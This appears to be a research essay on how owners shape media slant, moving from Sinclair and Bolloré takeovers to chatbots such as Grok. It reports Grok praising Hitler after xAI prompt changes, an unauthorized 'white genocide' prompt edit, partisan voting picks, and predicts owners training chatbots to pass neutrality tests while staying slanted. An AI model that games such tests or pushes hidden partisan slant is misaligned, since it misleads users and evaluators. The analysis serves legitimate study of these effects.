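The station's coverage of national politics rose by five points, but its rivals' coverage rose by two points without a sale. The estimated effect of the sale is the remaining three points. This method is called difference-in-differences. If T is the average for the outlets that changed owner (the "treated" outlets) and C is the average for the comparison outlets, then

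effect = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before).

Economists usually get the same number from a regression:

y = a + b × treated + c × after + d × (treated × after) + error.

"Treated" is 1 for the station that changed hands and 0 for the others, and "after" is 1 once the sale has gone through. In the example, b is the one-point gap before the sale, c is the two-point rise that all the stations shared, and d is the three-point effect of the sale. The regression also gives a margin of error and can adjust for factors such as time of day.

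The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the sale, the treated station would have changed by as much as the others did. The stations don't have to start at the same level. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, because they can't observe what the station would have aired had it not been sold, so they check whether the two groups moved together before the sale. If the station was already adding national politics, the buyer may have chosen it for that reason, and the estimated effect of the sale would include a change that was already under way.

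The sale also must not affect the comparison stations. The estimate will be too small if those stations copy the new owner's politics, and too large if they move the other way to attract unhappy viewers.

Even a perfect estimate compares the new owner with the old one, not with a neutral one. In the notation used earlier for owner-driven slant, with the same data and audience throughout,

S(new owner) − S(old owner) = owner-driven slant under the new owner − owner-driven slant under the old owner.

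The neutral owner's term cancels out, so the researcher doesn't have to guess what a neutral owner would do. But if a station becomes more conservative after a sale, the researcher can't tell from this method whether the buyer added a conservative slant or removed a liberal one.

### Sinclair buys ten newsrooms

The Sinclair Broadcast Group owns local television stations across the United States and makes them air certain centrally produced segments. In 2017, many of these featured Boris Epshteyn, a former Trump White House official. Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024) point out in *Media Consolidation* that research on American television conglomerates has focused almost exclusively on Sinclair. They build most directly on Martin and McCrain (2019), who studied Sinclair's purchase of the Bonten Media Group's stations in September 2017. Ten of those stations, in seven markets, produced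 their own news.

Martin and McCrain collected transcripts from 743 stations for June to December 2017 and cut them into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to sort the segments into 15 topics. Three were about national politics and two about local politics.

Compared with other stations in the same markets, the stations that Sinclair bought increased their coverage of national politics by about three percentage points, or roughly 25 percent. That is an extra 54 seconds in a half-hour newscast. Coverage of local politics fell by about 1.5 points.

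To measure slant, they adapted Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase method and applied it only to segments mostly about national politics. The purchased stations moved right by 0.023 on a scale on which members of Congress range from about −1 to 1. This is about one standard deviation among local stations, which sound much alike, though it would be a tiny difference in Congress. The two groups of stations had followed similar trends until the sale. The main limitation is that the result comes from ten stations and less than four months of coverage after the purchase.

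Viewer demand doesn't seem to explain the change. The average news show on the purchased stations lost about 600 households relative to its rivals, or 2.5 percent of a typical audience. The loss could be due to chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 700 households.

Sinclair probably had financial as well as political motives. A conglomerate can make one national segment and run it in dozens of cities, while a story about a school board is useful in only one. The purchased stations increased their coverage of Trump's scandals by about as much as their coverage of foreign policy, which is unexpected if Sinclair was trying to help Trump. They did not increase coverage of crime, which might have helped conservatives but requires local reporters. A neutral owner with as many stations would probably also have replaced some local politics with national politics, so that part of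 the change isn't owner-driven slant. Cost savings explain the move to the right less well, because a central studio can produce neutral segments just as cheaply.

### Other buyers did other things

Martin and colleagues later studied 216 acquisitions by the three largest owners of American television stations: 63 by Sinclair, 78 by Nexstar and 75 by Gray. They compared the acquired stations before and after each purchase, and with other stations in the same market.

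| Buyer | Local coverage | Length of advertising in local news | Viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair | Fell by around 10% | Rose by 6.4% | No detectable change |
| Nexstar | Rose by a similar amount | Rose by 4.3% | Ratings rose |
| Gray | No significant change | No significant change | No detectable change |

These results concern local coverage, not left-right slant, but they show that conglomerate ownership has no single effect on the news. All three companies are large, publicly traded and spread across the country, yet local coverage fell under Sinclair and rose under one of the others. A researcher who had studied only Sinclair might have concluded that large owners always cut local news.

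Stations that Sinclair had owned since before 2017 drew about 7,000 fewer households per show than their rivals in the same market, nearly 30 percent of a typical audience. Martin and McCrain therefore suggested that the small early losses at the Bonten stations might grow. However, the larger sample of 63 Sinclair acquisitions rules out an average loss of more than about 2.7 percent. Much of the gap at the older stations may have existed before Sinclair bought them, perhaps because it chose weaker stations. Martin and colleagues conclude that viewers do little to restrain an owner who wants to interfere with the news, whether to save money or for political reasons.

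### Bolloré takes over Canal+

Vincent Bolloré is a French billionaire whom journalists often compare to Rupert Murdoch. In 2015 he took control of Vivendi, the parent company of the television channels Canal+, C8 and what is now CNews, a 24-hour news channel. In *Hosting Media Bias*, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2024) measured how the channels' guests changed after the takeover.

Their data cover the main French television and radio outlets and identify the hosts and guests of each show. They matched guests to political groups using lists of election candidates and government appointees. For guests who were politically active but not politicians, such as think-tank commentators, they used think-tank membership, appearances at party events and public endorsements. They divided each show's length by its number of guests to estimate how much time each guest got. This measure doesn't account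 for tone, so a friendly interview and a hostile one count the same.

Before the takeover, radical-right guests' share of political airtime followed similar trends on Bolloré's channels and the comparison channels. Afterwards it rose on his channels by 2.0 percentage points more than on the comparison channels up to August 2017, and by 5.3 points more over the following two years. The average on the comparison channels was 7.6 percent. Because rival television channels might have reacted to the takeover, the researchers repeated the analysis with only radio stations as the comparison and found very similar results.

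These figures combine three channels that did not all change in the same way. The radical right's share rose on C8 and CNews, while political guests got less time overall on Canal+.

Another possible explanation is that left-wing guests refused to appear on Bolloré's channels, leaving more time for the radical right. Cagé and colleagues checked whether left-wing guests became less likely than other political guests to return after the takeover, and found no significant difference.

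French broadcasting rules are supposed to prevent this kind of shift. Channels must report how long politicians speak and divide that time roughly in line with each party's support. During the period studied, speaking time for commentators who weren't politicians didn't count. The increase in radical-right airtime was smaller when the researchers left those commentators out, which suggests that the channels used them to get around the rules.

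### Staff who stayed and staff who left

A new owner needs people to carry out the change in content. Hosts in France often choose their own guests, so they could in principle have kept inviting the same people.

Cagé and colleagues compared the same hosts on the same channels before and after the takeover. The radical right's share rose by 1.7 percentage points at first and 3.2 points later, about 83 percent and 60 percent of the total effects for those periods. So hosts who stayed produced most of the early shift, and the arrival of new hosts probably became more important over time.

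Many other hosts left after the takeover. On comparison channels, about 51 percent of hosts were still on the same channel a year later. The takeover reduced the share of hosts who stayed by about 15 percentage points on average, and by nearly 25 points for hosts working in 2016. Journalists, newscast hosts and people who interviewed politicians were the most likely to leave. Famous hosts, men and hosts who produced their own shows were more likely to stay, perhaps because they could negotiate better terms.

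Some hosts left for reasons other than protest. The researchers looked up 282 of the hosts who disappeared from the three channels and found information on 252. About 16 percent had left the media industry, and others had moved to print, sports television or production companies. A substantial number still worked for Bolloré's group but no longer appeared on air. Most of those who joined another major channel chose one that gave the right less airtime.

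In *Political Bias in the Media*, a later version of the same study, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2025) used salary data and found that the compliance of the journalists who stayed cost the new owner almost nothing. This is surprising if journalists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom, as some economists have argued, because an owner who takes that freedom away should then have to pay more. The researchers attribute the result to journalists' weak bargaining power in an industry in crisis. The journalists who would have demanded the largest raises may also have left, in which case the salaries of those who stayed understate what it would have cost to keep everyone.

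Collective resistance also failed at one newspaper, the *Journal du Dimanche*. According to the press-freedom organisation IPI, Bolloré acquired the paper and installed an editor who publicly supported the far-right politician Éric Zemmour. The staff went on strike for forty days in 2023, but the editor stayed, and around 60 journalists left after the strike.

### Journalists who change jobs

Takeovers show how staff respond to a new owner, while journalists' job moves show how much of an outlet's slant comes from its staff. The more the slant of a journalist's coverage changes after a move to a new employer, the more of it comes from the employer rather than the journalist.

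The French team followed 4,456 hosts who appeared on more than one channel, and treated each political group's share of a host's airtime as a sum:

share = host effect + channel effect + time effect + error.

The differences between channels, apart from the time effects, then split into

variance of channel effects + variance of average host effects + 2 × covariance of the two.

Cagé and colleagues estimate that channels account for around 80 percent of the variance in which side gets invited, and hosts for less than 10 percent. Around 10 percent comes from the covariance between the two, which is positive when hosts who favour one side tend to work for channels that favour it too. In the 2025 version, the share due to outlet-level decisions is three-quarters.

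"Outlet-level" covers the editors and the channel's target audience as well as the owner. Channels with the same owner differed widely in how much politics they covered but tended to favour the same side, which is a hint that owners matter. A company that only wanted to maximise its audience might have aimed its channels at different political groups.

Boxell and colleagues used their news article classifier, which outperformed phrase counts, to track the slant of American newspaper journalists between 2013 and 2018. When journalists moved to another newspaper, their average slant immediately shifted by about 77 percent of the gap between the old newspaper and the new one, with no sign of gradual learning.

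In the fullest model, differences between journalists account for about 10 percent of the variation in slant between articles. The model treats half of that variation as random, so journalists account for about 20 percent of the rest. A separate method finds that they account for about 14 percent of the differences in average slant between newspapers. These estimates depend on strong assumptions about which journalists move to which newspapers. For example, a journalist who has grown more conservative might look for a job at a conservative newspaper, and the method could then wrongly attribute the journalist's change to the newspaper.

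The model also suggests why the share is so low. It treats an article's slant as a compromise between the journalist's and the newspaper's preferences, with a weight of 40 percent on the journalist's. But the preferences of Democratic and Republican journalists are only 0.10 apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of the most liberal and most conservative groups of newspapers are 0.71 apart. Replacing an all-Democratic workforce with an all-Republican one would move the average article by only 0.21 standard deviations if each group of newspapers stayed the same size. An owner can therefore change the slant more by changing the newspaper's preference than by hiring journalists from the other party.

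### The wider record

Sinclair and Bolloré attract researchers because their politics are well known. In *Does Media Ownership Matter for Journalistic Content?*, Theine, Bartsch and Tröger (2025) reviewed 56 studies published between 2000 and 2023, covering a broader set of cases. They classified 33 as finding a strong influence of ownership, 13 as finding a weak one, 7 as finding no systematic influence, and 3 as unclear.

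This is good evidence that ownership often influences content, but it doesn't show how much. The reviewers call the evidence overwhelming, but they counted an influence as strong if the original study used words such as "significant" or "systematic", and a statistically significant effect can be very small. They also searched mainly for peer-reviewed articles, and journals may be less willing to publish a study that finds no effect.

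The 56 studies also differ in subject. Only about a third are about owners promoting their political interests, and many of the others are about owners' business interests or compare public broadcasters with commercial ones. One of the most direct studies examined more than 400 memos from Arthur Hays Sulzberger, who published the *New York Times* in the 1950s, and found that he had a pervasive influence on both opinion pieces and news. By contrast, a study of South African newspapers found that racist stereotypes of Black people did not change significantly after considerable Black ownership replaced white ownership. A new owner may leave the old editors and habits in place, or may have other priorities.

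### Why takeovers look so much bigger than the owner share

Sinclair shifted the slant of the stations it bought by a full standard deviation. This is compatible with the finding that owners explained only about 4 percent of the variation in slant among newspapers.

Most owners may do very little. Suppose a fraction p of outlets belong to political owners who shift slant by d standard deviations, and all other owners have no effect. If the political owners are spread evenly across markets, owners explain this share of the total variance:

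p(1 − p)d².

With p = 0.04 and d = 1, the share is 3.8 percent, so one outlet in 25 with an owner like Sinclair would be enough to produce the newspaper result. A small average share is therefore compatible with a few owners who have large effects, but many owners with small effects could give the same figure.

The two kinds of study also select owners differently. A study of all newspapers includes hundreds that nobody has accused of pushing a political agenda, while takeover studies tend to pick buyers with a reputation for doing so. Estimates from takeover studies are therefore a fair guide to what a political owner can do, but they predict poorly what the next buyer will do.

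The findings also depend on what the researchers measured. Gentzkow and Shapiro averaged slant across a thousand phrases in a year of news. The Sinclair score used only segments about national politics, and the French study measured how time was divided among political guests. Bolloré's takeover had no significant effect on the total time political guests received, so a measure of how much politics the channels covered would have missed the change in how that time was divided.

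The findings on how much slant costs an owner are the hardest to reconcile. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that moving one standard deviation from the most profitable slant would cost a newspaper about 18 percent of its variable profit. The Bonten stations moved about that far and lost few viewers, if any. This may be partly because people watch local news for the weather, crime and sports, which a new owner can leave alone. The stations were also slightly to the left of their rivals before the sale, so the move may not have taken them far from what their viewers wanted. The newspaper estimate is also imprecise. Chatbots, like local news, have many uses besides politics, so the television result is probably the better guide to how their users would react.

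### Predictions for chatbots

Past press takeovers suggest five predictions. Testing each one requires slant scores from before and after a change of owner, with other companies' chatbots as the comparison group.

1. **Most changes of control will barely move a chatbot's slant, and a few will move it a lot.** Sinclair and Nexstar took local coverage in opposite directions, and Gray left it alone. The large shifts should follow the arrival of owners or chief executives who have announced political aims. If shifts are about equally large under leaders with no such aims, the prediction is wrong. There are few AI companies, so this test could take years.

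2. **Slant will move to wherever nobody is counting.** Bolloré's channels gave more time to commentators whom the airtime rules ignored. If a government or company adopts a fixed test of neutrality, a political owner's chatbot should improve on the test questions and remain slanted on new questions about the same topics, or in its choice of sources. Any company might train its chatbot to pass a test, so the gap has to be larger for political owners than for others.

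3. **Few users will leave.** A shift as large as one standard deviation of the differences between major chatbots should cost an owner no more than a few percent of users in the first three months. Sinclair's viewers mostly stayed, even though they could change the channel with a remote control. A larger loss would mean that chatbot users care more about slant than television viewers do, or notice it more easily.

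4. **Written guidelines will matter more than the politics of the people who rate answers.** Journalists' own preferences explained little of the slant in newspapers, and their articles changed quickly when they changed employers. A company could test this by having Democratic and Republican raters rank the same answers under two different sets of guidelines, then training a model on each set of rankings. The prediction fails if changing the raters moves the model as much as changing the guidelines does.

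5. **With no journalists to resist or leave, changes will be faster and harder to notice from outside.** At Bolloré's channels, the shift grew over about four years as some hosts adapted and others were gone. A strike and a wave of departures showed the public that something was happening. A chatbot's owner can change the instructions for every conversation in a day, with the help of only a few employees. Most of the effect of new instructions should therefore appear within days, with no unusual rise in staff departures. There are two reasons the prediction could fail. AI engineers are probably harder to replace than television journalists, so a few of them might be able to block a change that a whole newsroom could not. And a model may keep part of its old slant from training, much as journalists who moved kept about a quarter of the gap between their old newspaper and their new one. In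 that case new instructions would have only a partial effect until the company retrained the model.

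## Separating the owner's direction from the training data

Some of a model's slant comes from training text that nobody at the company wrote. To measure how much of a chatbot's slant its owner is responsible for, a researcher first has to work out how much each stage of building the product adds.

### Adding up the layers

Suppose a researcher could score the slant of a base model, then score it again after post-training, after adding the system prompt, and after switching on web search. Each step changes the score, so

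deployed slant = base-model slant + change from post-training + change from the system prompt + change from retrieval.

The changes always add up to the difference between the first and last scores, because each change is the gap between two successive scores. But the size of a change can depend on which layers are already in place. The table gives scores for Elm, an invented chatbot. Negative scores are to the left and positive scores to the right.

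| Version of Elm | Slant score |
|---|---|
| Base model | −30 |
| After post-training | −20 |
| After post-training, with the system prompt | −16 |
| After post-training, with web search | −26 |
| After post-training, with both | +4 |

Elm's system prompt tells it to distrust large news organisations. With search off, this instruction moves Elm only 4 points to the right. With search on and no such instruction, Elm reads mostly large news sites, and its answers move 6 points to the left. With both search and the instruction, Elm skips those sites, relies on smaller ones further right, and ends up at +4.

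If the researcher adds the prompt first, the prompt accounts for 4 points and search for 20. If search comes first, it accounts for −6 points and the prompt for 30. So the same scores can imply that search moves Elm 20 points to the right or 6 points to the left, depending on the order.

One solution is to average over the possible orders. The prompt's share is then

½ [(−16 − (−20)) + (4 − (−26))] = ½ (4 + 30) = 17,

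and search's share is ½ (20 − 6) = 7. Together with the base model's −30 and the 10 points from post-training, these add up to +4. With three layers there are six orders to average over, and with four there are 24. Economists call the result the Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Post-training has to come first in Elm's case because base models follow instructions poorly, so a score for "base model plus system prompt" would mean little.

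Averaging gives each layer half of the 26 points that appear only when the prompt and search work together, a convention that doesn't suit every question. If Elm already searched the web when its owner added the instruction, deleting the instruction would move Elm from +4 to −26, so the effect of the owner's decision is 30 points rather than the 17 that averaging gives.

Outsiders can measure only some of these terms. Meta and Alibaba have released both base and post-trained versions of some of their models, so anyone can score the two versions and subtract. With a closed product such as ChatGPT, outsiders usually can't test the base model. They can use the developer interface to test the post-trained model without the app's system prompt, but that score can't separate the effect of the web data from the effect of the company's post-training. The effect of the system prompt is easier to measure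 if the company publishes the text, and the effect of retrieval is easier to measure if users can turn search off.

### The politics of the training text

A few developers publish their training text, so researchers can search it for the source of the base model's slant. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training collections don't overlap. They took large random samples of English documents, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

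| Text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Most of the training text is neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection. The true imbalance may be larger, because the labelling models were more likely to label a left-leaning document as neutral than to make the same mistake with a right-leaning one. The post-training text contains less political content than the pretraining text, but that content is much more lopsided.

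Ceron and colleagues then compared the training text with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They scored the text on each issue by subtracting the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then dividing by the total of the two. To find the models' positions, they collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, varying the wording and instructions. The correlation between a model's positions and those of its training text averaged 0.88. It was 0.96 for OLMo 3 after training on example answers, and 0.66 (not statistically significant) for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers.

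These correlations are weaker evidence of cause than they appear. Each rests on eight issues, and five of the seven model-and-text pairs are versions of OLMo 3. The text collections also take very similar positions, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own training text, and that text correlates at 0.96 with another collection, the model must correlate at 0.71 or more with text it wasn't trained on. The high correlation therefore can't show that a model's positions came from its own training text.

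The pretraining text and the model's answers could also share a cause. If most people who write online favour environmental protection, the people who write and rate example answers may favour it too, and the finished model would match the web even if pretraining had no effect on its politics. Ceron and colleagues say their results don't show that changing the text would change the model's behaviour. Testing that requires changing the text, training the model on it and scoring the model again.

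### Slant from a government that doesn't own the model

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *State media control influences large language models*. They took Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on relatively little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set was newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted. The second was other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first by topic and date. The third was a random sample of Chinese web pages. They then gave each version the same kind of English post-training.

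The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared its answers with those of the model without the extra documents. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 percent of the time. Training on the other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered that it was, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

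The result is convincing because the matched articles cover similar events in the same language and also come from state-controlled media. The extra shift must therefore come from something about the scripted text. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in languages with similar writing systems, particularly Japanese.

This experiment was the third of six studies. The first two checked whether ordinary models are trained on such text. In a large public collection of web text, 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese total, shared long passages with scripted articles or articles from a Communist Party study app. That is about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. The second study gave commercial models the first ten words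 of phrases typical of this material. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

The last three studies looked for the effect in commercial models. In the fourth, research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for questions unrelated to China. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked online. The sixth covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

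The results from comparing commercial models have other possible explanations. For example, companies may put less effort into post-training in Chinese than in English. The training experiment shows causation, but in a small model that was given the scripted news near the end of its training, when the articles may have more effect than they would mixed into trillions of words. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely the experiment matches what companies do. They argue that state media influence best explains all six results together, which seems reasonable.

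The Chinese government has no power over how OpenAI or Anthropic runs its chatbots, so this slant is not owner-driven, except for any part that a neutral owner would have filtered out. By contrast, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* examines models whose makers must by law restrict politically sensitive content. The government therefore counts as an owner of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, although it is only one source of ChatGPT's training text.

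Comparing a chatbot's answers across languages might help to tell the two routes apart. Slant from Chinese training text should be stronger in Chinese than in English, while a legal restriction could apply to every language. This test would fail if a company enforced the restrictions only for users in China.

### What post-training changes

Outsiders can post-train an open model themselves. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was for, against or neutral on the topic.

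In the first stage, the models learned from example answers. One set, WildChat, contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbot. The other, Alpaca, contains tasks and answers that a language model wrote. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first 9 percent of training. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the share supporting immigration by 15 points.

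The second stage teaches a model to prefer some answers to others. Bhatia and colleagues tried three common methods with a popular public set of ratings and concluded that this stage rarely changes the stances learned in the first. The preferred and rejected answers usually took nearly the same political position, so the ratings gave the model little political information to learn from. "Rarely" may be too strong, since support for action on climate change rose by 20 percentage points with one method and 27 with another. When the researchers built pairs of answers that clearly disagreed, preference training could shift the stances, although the result depended on the method.

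An owner who wants to change a chatbot's politics would probably get faster results by replacing the example answers than by recruiting different raters. Even new rating guidelines would do little if all the answers available to raters had the same slant.

Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made the models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, anyone who trains a model on those conversations copies some of OpenAI's editorial choices. A chatbot's slant can thus come from the owner of a different chatbot.

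Ceron and colleagues put more weight on pretraining. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, and post-training mostly made its positions stronger. The two studies are compatible, because the example answers used in OLMo 3's post-training lean the same way as its pretraining text. OLMo 3 therefore can't show which would have more influence if they disagreed, which is what an owner who wants to reverse a model's politics would need to know.

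### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions

The system prompt gives outsiders their best evidence of an owner's direction. In 2025, the *New York Times* tested Grok with 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that journalists used the developer interface to run Grok with system prompts xAI had used at different dates. If the underlying model stays the same, any consistent change in the answers must come from the prompt.

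One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May 16, Grok said it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. In June, a user of Musk's social network X complained that Grok had called right-wing violence deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By July 6, xAI had told Grok in its prompt to give "politically incorrect" answers. With that prompt, Grok told the *Times* that data since 2016 associated the left with more violent incidents.

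Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that the new instructions also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Grok then publicly praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. On July 11, the company told Grok to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly. Grok had said on July 8 that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but after this change it said there were two. On July 15, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

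By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

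These counts are weak evidence of a general move to the right. If 22 answers had moved right and 14 left, for instance, a coin toss for each answer would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The counts also don't measure how far each answer moved. The case for owner direction rests more on the sequence of events. Musk complained about a particular kind of answer, promised a fix, and got a new prompt that reversed that kind of answer.

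The leftward moves may have happened because the instructions set an attitude without stating positions. The phrase "politically incorrect" doesn't specify a position on abortion, so the model's answer depends on its training. An owner could get more predictable results by writing out the positions he wants, but anyone who saw the prompt would then know what he had ordered.

The *Times* also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without the public chatbot's instructions. The Decoder reports that its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, and concludes that the public version's slant resulted from deliberate editorial choices. That conclusion is fair for the system prompt, but the comparison can't show whether xAI also changed Grok's politics during post-training, since both versions would contain those changes.

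Political changes to a system prompt don't always come from the owner, and the prompt's text can't show who approved them. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa after someone added a passage about it to the system prompt. xAI said an employee did this without permission. If that is true, the change was deliberate and political, but the owner did not direct it.

### Voting advice and web search

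In October 2026, the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections. Both models had web search. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Convovo told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT picked the Democrat in 97 percent.

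Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts for the 479 races in the main sample. Convovo asked about each race three times, for 1,437 answers per model.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Picked the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Picked someone else | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

GPT picked the Democrat in 75 percent of all its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 66 percent of its. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models weren't simply recommending the likely winner.

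Part of the difference may come from the models' sources. Grok's search results included X in 41 percent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent, and the website of the conservative campaign group Turning Point Action in 23 percent. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia.

Grok rarely picked a candidate without web search. *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (Begeek, 2026) reports that it declined in 27 of 30 cases without web access. 林 reports that Convovo ran a larger test with search off but listed the candidates and their parties in the prompt. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43.

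The layer equation attributes nearly all of Grok's slant on this task to retrieval, because Grok without search hardly ever answers and so shows almost no slant. This does not establish that retrieval causes Grok's Republican picks, since the model writes its own search queries and chooses which results to rely on. Search may supply the slant, or it may only give a model that already leans right enough material to stop refusing.

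A researcher could help separate these explanations by saving the pages each model found, giving GPT's pages to Grok and Grok's to GPT, and asking the same question with search off. If the models' picks swap too, retrieval is the main cause, but if each model's picks stay the same, the main cause is training or hidden instructions. Grok might refuse to answer in this test too, which would leave the question open.

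Grok may have received hidden instructions. Convovo added no system prompt, but each request to Grok still contained about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers could neither read nor remove. The extra text may only explain how to use the search tool, but outsiders can't be sure that Grok runs without its owner's instructions in the developer interface until they can read the tokens.

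Retrieval can also produce slant that no owner wanted. The five models that steered left-leaning Japanese voter profiles to the Communist Party came from three companies, and other parties held the same positions on the relevant issues. Miyazaki and Hall traced the recommendations to the party's website and its newspaper, *Akahata*, which are free to read online and were among the sources the models cited most. The models often treated the newspaper as independent journalism. Stanford FSI notes that Japan's major news outlets have put up technical barriers to access. When the profiles contained no policy views, three of the five models often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party.

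In Japan, the models made the same mistake regardless of who owned them, which suggests the mistake came from the web. In the American test, two models with access to largely the same web reached opposite results, so at least part of the cause must be specific to each company's product. That could be the owner's politics, but it could also be a difference in search tools that nobody chose for political reasons.

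OpenAI objected that the test is weak evidence about ChatGPT. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, quotes a spokesperson who said that Convovo had used the developer interface with a prompt that explicitly required a recommendation, and that ChatGPT is designed to be objective by default. Both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question. SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, didn't respond in time for publication.

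There is good evidence for OpenAI's point about ordinary use. Just before the election, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 Americans ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT could use its memory of past conversations, its answers moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This shift comes from the user, and a test through the developer interface would miss it.

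The underlying model may still be slanted despite the refusals. Parikh told reporters that simple prompts got the consumer apps to make recommendations, and that these largely matched his earlier results. He thinks the same preferences could show up in answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. Other companies build products on the developer interface, and their users don't get ChatGPT's safeguards, so they depend on those companies to add their own. The Convovo test is therefore useful evidence about the models, though it is a poor guide to what most people see.

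### Choosing the data is also the owner's decision

The hardest objection to this approach is that the base model's slant also depends on the owner. The company decides which websites to collect, which documents to throw away and which archives to pay for. An owner who wanted a conservative chatbot could start with those choices, and an outsider who attributed the base model's slant to the data alone would miss the owner's influence.

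The objection is correct. Owner-driven slant holds fixed the data *available* to the company, not the data it selects. Each layer therefore has to be compared with what a neutral owner would have built:

owner-driven slant = (actual base − neutral base) + (actual post-training − neutral post-training) + (actual prompt − neutral prompt) + (actual retrieval − neutral retrieval).

The first term compares the slant of two base models, and the others compare the changes that the later layers cause. Elm's base model scored −30, so it leans left. If a neutral owner filtering the same web would have produced a base model at −34, Elm's owner moved the model 4 points to the right through its filtering, a shift that can't be seen from the layer scores alone.

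The term "available" is also ambiguous. Waight and colleagues point out that state media are often free to read, while many independent news organisations charge readers, and some are suing AI companies over the use of their work. The data available to a company therefore depends partly on how much it spends on licences. The sensible rule is to count a source as available if a neutral owner could have bought it, and then ask whether a business with no political aims would have thought it worth the price.

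Some evidence suggests that ordinary filtering has little effect on the political slant of training data. The pretraining collections that Ceron and colleagues compared were filtered to different degrees but contained similar political positions, although the strength of those positions differed on foreign and economic policy. However, none of the developers seems to have been trying to change the politics of the text, so the comparison doesn't show how much filtering could matter if one did.

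A deliberate filter could be hard to notice. In the main OLMo 3 sample, 18,196 documents leaned left and 10,260 leaned right. Discarding 44 percent of the left-leaning documents would make the two sides equal while removing less than 2 percent of the sample. Nobody has tested how far this would move the finished model. The Llama experiment suggests that fairly small amounts of text can have a large effect, at least when they come late in training.

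Filtering out state media would be harder. Only 12 percent of the web documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated news came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copies. Companies would also have to filter before training, because research cited by Waight and colleagues suggests that they can't easily remove the influence of particular texts afterward without making the model worse.

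Ceron and colleagues call for developers to document their training data. That would help, but a list of sources can't show how their selection affected the model. The table lists the main disclosures that would settle the question.

| What the company discloses | What outsiders could then work out |
|---|---|
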